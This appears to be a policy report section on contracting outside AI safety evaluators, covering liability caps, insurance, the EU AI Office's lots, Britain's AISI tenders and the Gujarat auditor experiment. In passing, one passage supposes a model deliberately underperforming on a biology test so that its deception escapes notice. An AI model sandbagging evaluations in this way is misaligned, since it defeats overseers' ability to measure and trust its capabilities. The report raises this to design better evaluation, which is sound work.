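A developer that pays an evaluator in advance could lose the money if the evaluator went bankrupt or did poor work. Buyers sometimes ask for a bank guarantee to cover this risk, but a bank may want a new evaluator to deposit the same amount in cash, leaving the evaluator with no extra money to fund the work. Smaller and more frequent advances would limit the loss without a guarantee.

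### Insurance requirements and lots

An insurance requirement is sensible only if insurers sell the cover it specifies. If every available policy excludes AI, no bidder can honestly meet a requirement for $10 million of cover without that exclusion. A buyer would get more honest bids by requiring ordinary professional insurance and covering the AI risk with an indemnity.

When insurance must be in place also matters to an evaluator that may bid for several contracts and win one. Under Britain's Procurement Act 2023, a public buyer can't require suppliers to have insurance for a contract before the award. A bidder therefore only has to show that it could buy the policy, and it pays the premium if it wins. A private developer could easily adopt the same rule.

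Splitting a large contract into lots lets specialists bid for only the work they can do. A biology group could test for weapons risks without also having to recruit hackers. But some dangers span more than one lot. If a model deliberately did badly on a biology test, the biology team might miss the deception, while the team looking for deception might never see that test. The buyer also has more contracts to manage, and each contractor repeats some security work.

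### The European Commission's tender

The largest public example is the European Commission AI Office's 2025 tender for contractors to help it enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. The EU's Digital Europe Programme funded the tender, which was worth €9,080,000 in total, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Bids were due by August 25, 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025).

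The table lists the six lots and the organisations known to be working on them. The values come from *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post by an adviser on EU tenders. A dash means no source cited here names a contractor.

| Lot | Value | Known contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | €1.8 million | FAR.AI leads a consortium |
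| Hacking | €2 million | – |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | Probably METR, which has an AI Office contract on this subject |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI is a subcontractor |
| Risks to society, such as discrimination | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group |
| Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | – |

Most of the lots include similar tasks. Contractors hold workshops on how a disaster might happen, build tests that only the Commission can use, and brief it regularly on new developments, according to the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice. They also do complex evaluations "ad hoc and on demand", such as studies of how much a model helps people carry out an attack. These would be hard to price because a bidder can't know how many the Commission will want.

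An adviser complained in a post that the same consultants kept winning EU tenders on AI because they knew the paperwork, while organisations with expertise in AI safety didn't apply. The adviser said that an organisation with fewer than 15 staff would need a partner. The adviser's company sells help with bids, so it had a reason to make the process sound difficult.

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, won the weapons lot with SecureBio and the French non-profit SaferAI (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). But the lot on risks to society went to Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy that had already helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice. Neither announcement includes the number of bidders, so we can't tell whether the lots attracted many new firms.

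Even a lot of this size needed a large team. FAR.AI's consortium also has three subcontractors, so six organisations share a three-year contract. If they received the full €1.8 million and split it equally, each would get €100,000 a year.

The tender notice gives no liability or payment terms. EEAS's *Service Contract*, a 2025 draft from the EU's diplomatic service for advice on buying medical insurance, shows the kind of terms an EU body can offer. It caps the contractor's liability to the buyer at three times the value of the contract, except in cases of gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. The same cap applies if a third party successfully sues the buyer over the contractor's actions, but not if the third party sues the contractor directly.

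Under these terms, the contractor for a €1.8 million lot could owe the Commission up to €5.4 million. Consortium members are also liable for each other's work, so SecureBio could have to pay the whole €5.4 million for a partner's mistake. That is 18 times what it would receive from the contract if the members split the money equally. A subcontractor is safer because only the main contractor is liable to the buyer for the subcontractor's work, although the main contractor may try to recover the money from the subcontractor.

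FAR.AI's announcement calls the policy institute GovAI and two other organisations subcontractors, while SecureBio (2026) lists them as members of the consortium. If the Commission used similar contract terms, GovAI would prefer to be a subcontractor.

The draft also requires insurance "as reasonably required by standard practice in the industry". AI evaluation, unlike insurance broking, has no standard practice yet, so a cautious bidder might buy too much cover or decide not to bid.

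The diplomatic service pays within 30 days of receiving an invoice, but it can suspend that deadline by sending comments on the work. It makes no advance or interim payments. An evaluator could hardly work for three years on those terms, so the Commission probably pays for its AI contracts in stages. EFSA, the EU's food safety agency, did this in a €268,800 contract. It paid nothing in advance but offered three interim payments as it approved the contractor's work, the first of €53,760.

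These contracts are easier for evaluators to accept than an audit of a developer, because they involve advising a regulator that doesn't need the evaluators to approve a particular model before release. Evaluators may still handle dangerous information, and a developer that dislikes the Commission's decision could criticise their work.

### Britain's bidding record

Britain's AI Security Institute sought a partner for research and tests on hacking and on AI systems that act autonomously. It received 18 tenders, 13 of them from small and medium-sized firms, according to *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), an award notice from DSIT, the ministry that runs the institute. Rethink Priorities UK, itself a small or medium-sized organisation, won the £5 million contract.

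At least 18 suppliers were willing to do evaluation work for a government. The notice doesn't show how many could have done it well, or how many stayed away because of the terms. The institute didn't split the contract into lots, so small firms will sometimes bid for a fairly large contract even when it isn't divided. The notice gives an initial estimate of £2.5 million, half the final value, but doesn't explain the increase.

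Competition is much weaker for some specialised work. A notice on Britain's Find a Tender service records that a buyer awarded SaferAI a contract in October 2025 without holding a competition, on the grounds that only SaferAI could do the work for technical reasons. SaferAI is also in FAR.AI's consortium, and SecureBio works for the EU, the American government, OpenAI and Anthropic. Better contract terms may therefore lead buyers to compete for the same few people before the terms attract anyone new.

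A buyer can learn which terms deter firms by asking them before it issues the tender. DSIT did something similar when it planned a £19.5 million agreement with several suppliers of AI safety research, first inviting suppliers to an online session on the proposal. Firms may be more candid in such a session than in a bid, where objecting to the contract could lose them the work.

### Government guidance on unlimited liability

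Britain and Australia both advise their officials against demanding too much from suppliers. The British government's *Sourcing Playbook* grew out of guidance published in 2019, a year after Carillion, a large government contractor, collapsed. The playbook tells departments to give each risk to whoever can manage it best, and not to ask for unlimited liability except in rare cases, such as where the law requires it.

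By default, the government's standard Public Sector Contract limits each side's liability in a year to £5 million or 150% of that year's estimated charges, whichever is greater. On an audit worth £2 million a year, the limit would be £5 million. The department can change these figures, and the award notice for the AI Security Institute's contract doesn't say which limit applied.

An Australian government guide to information technology contracts advises agencies to cap suppliers' liability in most cases, at a level based on a risk assessment. Under Australia's procurement rules, officials should not transfer a risk to a supplier when the government is better placed to manage it. But Australian technology contracts have often left breaches of confidentiality outside the cap, and such a breach could be the largest risk in the contract for an evaluator that holds a developer's secrets.

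There appears to be no published study of whether either country's guidance increased the number of bidders. The 18 British tenders don't settle the question, because nobody ran the same competition with unlimited liability for comparison. The guidance is still evidence of what two large buyers think deters suppliers. Those governments had a reason to keep demanding unlimited liability, since they would have collected any damages, yet they advised against it.

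### When a developer can't find an evaluator

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) must have qualified outside evaluators assess their models. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a developer is exempt if its model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

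Appendix 3.5 of the Code gives an early public call, open for 20 business days, as an example of a reasonable effort. If the effort fails, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. The Code doesn't specify how much extra caution this requires.

The rule depends mainly on whether the developer searched for an evaluator, and little on the terms it offered. If a developer advertised a two-week audit with unlimited liability, no indemnity and payment only after it accepted the report, every competent evaluator would refuse. The developer could then argue that it had tried to find one and release the model without an outside evaluation. The AI Office might reject this argument, but the developer could show that it had made a genuine public call and received no responses.

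This can happen without any dishonesty if the developer's lawyers simply send out the company's usual supplier contract. The AI Office could prevent it by publishing minimum terms and treating a developer's search for evaluators as reasonable only if the developer offered those terms. They might include a cap on liability, protection against third-party claims, enough time and a right to publish. The AI Office could also require developers to report why evaluators refused, which would provide evidence the field lacks about their willingness to do audits.

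Other parts of the Code make it cheaper to evaluate a model after release. Developers must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced versions, including some with few safety restrictions, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Free access doesn't cover the pay of the evaluators' staff. Smaller developers can ask the AI Office for help with post-release monitoring.

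### Separating the payer from the evaluator

Better terms from a developer still leave the developer choosing the evaluator. Several proposals would give that choice, or the payment, to someone else.

Under a pooled fund, developers would pay into a common account and an independent board would hire the evaluators. If six developers each paid $4 million a year, the fund could buy 12 audits a year at $2 million each. The board could offer every evaluator the same liability cap and payment schedule, so a small organisation wouldn't have to negotiate with a company thousands of times richer. It could reserve some money for audits that take longer than planned.

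American public companies pay a compulsory fee that supports the body overseeing their auditors, though each company still hires its own auditor. A voluntary fund for AI would be weaker, because a developer could stop paying after a harsh report. A developer that can't choose its evaluator can also hinder the work by delaying access, so the fund would need an agreement that covers access as well as money.

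The state would license independent verification organizations, but developers would usually choose and pay them. *Regulatory Markets* (Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, 2023) makes the general case for this arrangement. Under its proposal, the government sets the results it wants, licenses private regulators that can achieve them, and requires companies to buy the services of one. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the companies buying these services.

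A licence could attract new firms by giving them steadier demand and a clearer standard to meet. But developers would prefer the most lenient licensed organisation, as banks did with rating agencies, unless the state checked the results and withdrew licences. A state with only three licensed organisations might be reluctant to close one. A licence also does not protect evaluators from lawsuits unless the law provides that protection.

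Insurers could also choose evaluators. In the 1860s, the Hartford Steam Boiler company began inspecting the boilers it insured, because it had to pay when one exploded. An insurer that covered a developer's AI risks would similarly want an evaluator that found real problems, and it would have no AI product of its own to protect.

However, an insurer has a financial reason to prevent losses only up to its policy limit. Suppose a $2 million audit would reduce the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The audit would save the people who would suffer the loss $50 million on average. An insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million would save only $250,000, so it wouldn't pay for the audit. Insurers may therefore fund good checks for common, moderate losses but too few for catastrophes. At present, most insurers don't want to cover AI.

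### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who pays auditors comes from Gujarat, India, where the state required many factories to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. The factories chose and paid the auditors themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

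The experiment covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for the new system and left the rest as they were. Under the new system:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random;
- the auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to pay for proper measurements and a modest profit;
- independent engineers repeated some of the measurements soon after the auditor's visit;
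- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but the repeated measurements showed that the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one. The factories also reduced their pollution modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest ones.

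The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so we can't tell how much of the effect was due to random assignment, central payment or the repeated measurements. They also didn't change the auditors' legal liability or count how many refused to take part, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about willingness, though it is good evidence about honesty. It does show that auditors would work for a fixed fee and have their work checked when the fee covered the cost of doing the job properly.

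An AI version would be harder to run. An engineer can measure the same chimney again in a few hours, but repeating an AI evaluation takes a second team with the same access. A cheaper method would be to rerun a random sample of the tests and check the original records. Random assignment also needs enough qualified evaluators. If only four organisations were available and two had conflicts of interest, the draw would be between the other two.

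### Do easier terms attract careless evaluators?

In the worked example, the cap and indemnity change only the decision of the large firm, which could pay for its mistakes. The example therefore doesn't support the objection that these terms would attract firms planning to do poor work.

A buyer can also avoid choosing mainly on price. The AI Security Institute gave 70% of its marks for quality, 20% for price and 10% for social value. In the earlier example, the small evaluator could charge $1.625 million, while the unprotected large firm needed $3.575 million. Under a common scoring formula, in which the cheapest bid gets all 20 points for price, the large firm would get about nine. It could close the 11-point gap with a better plan.

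The objection is stronger when applied to how firms behave after they win. Suppose some extra checks cost $200,000 and reduce the chance of an outsider's $200 million judgment from 0.5% to 0.3%. Without protection, the checks save the large firm $400,000 on average, which is more than they cost. With the government indemnity, they save it only $10,000, because it never pays more than $5 million. The indemnity therefore leaves the large firm with as little financial reason to be careful as the small evaluator already had.

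The indemnity therefore needs conditions. The evaluator could lose it for skipping an agreed check or hiding a conflict of interest. This would give the large firm a strong reason to complete the agreed checks, as long as they are specific enough for the firm to know when it has complied.

A firm with few assets would worry much less about losing the indemnity than a firm with more to lose, but it would worry about a reviewer repeating its tests. Suppose the reviewer has a 30% chance of discovering that the evaluator skipped the tests, and the evaluator then forfeits $1 million of its fee. Skipping them saves $200,000 but loses an average of $300,000 in fees, so even a small evaluator should do the work.

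It would be better for a neutral third party, rather than the developer, to hold that $1 million until the review is over, because the developer could use it to influence the report. Either way, the evaluator would receive only the other $1 million during a job that costs $1.5 million, so it would need at least $500,000 of its own to finish. If the buyer paid the full fee early and tried to recover the money later, the job would be easier to finance, but the evaluator might already have spent it.
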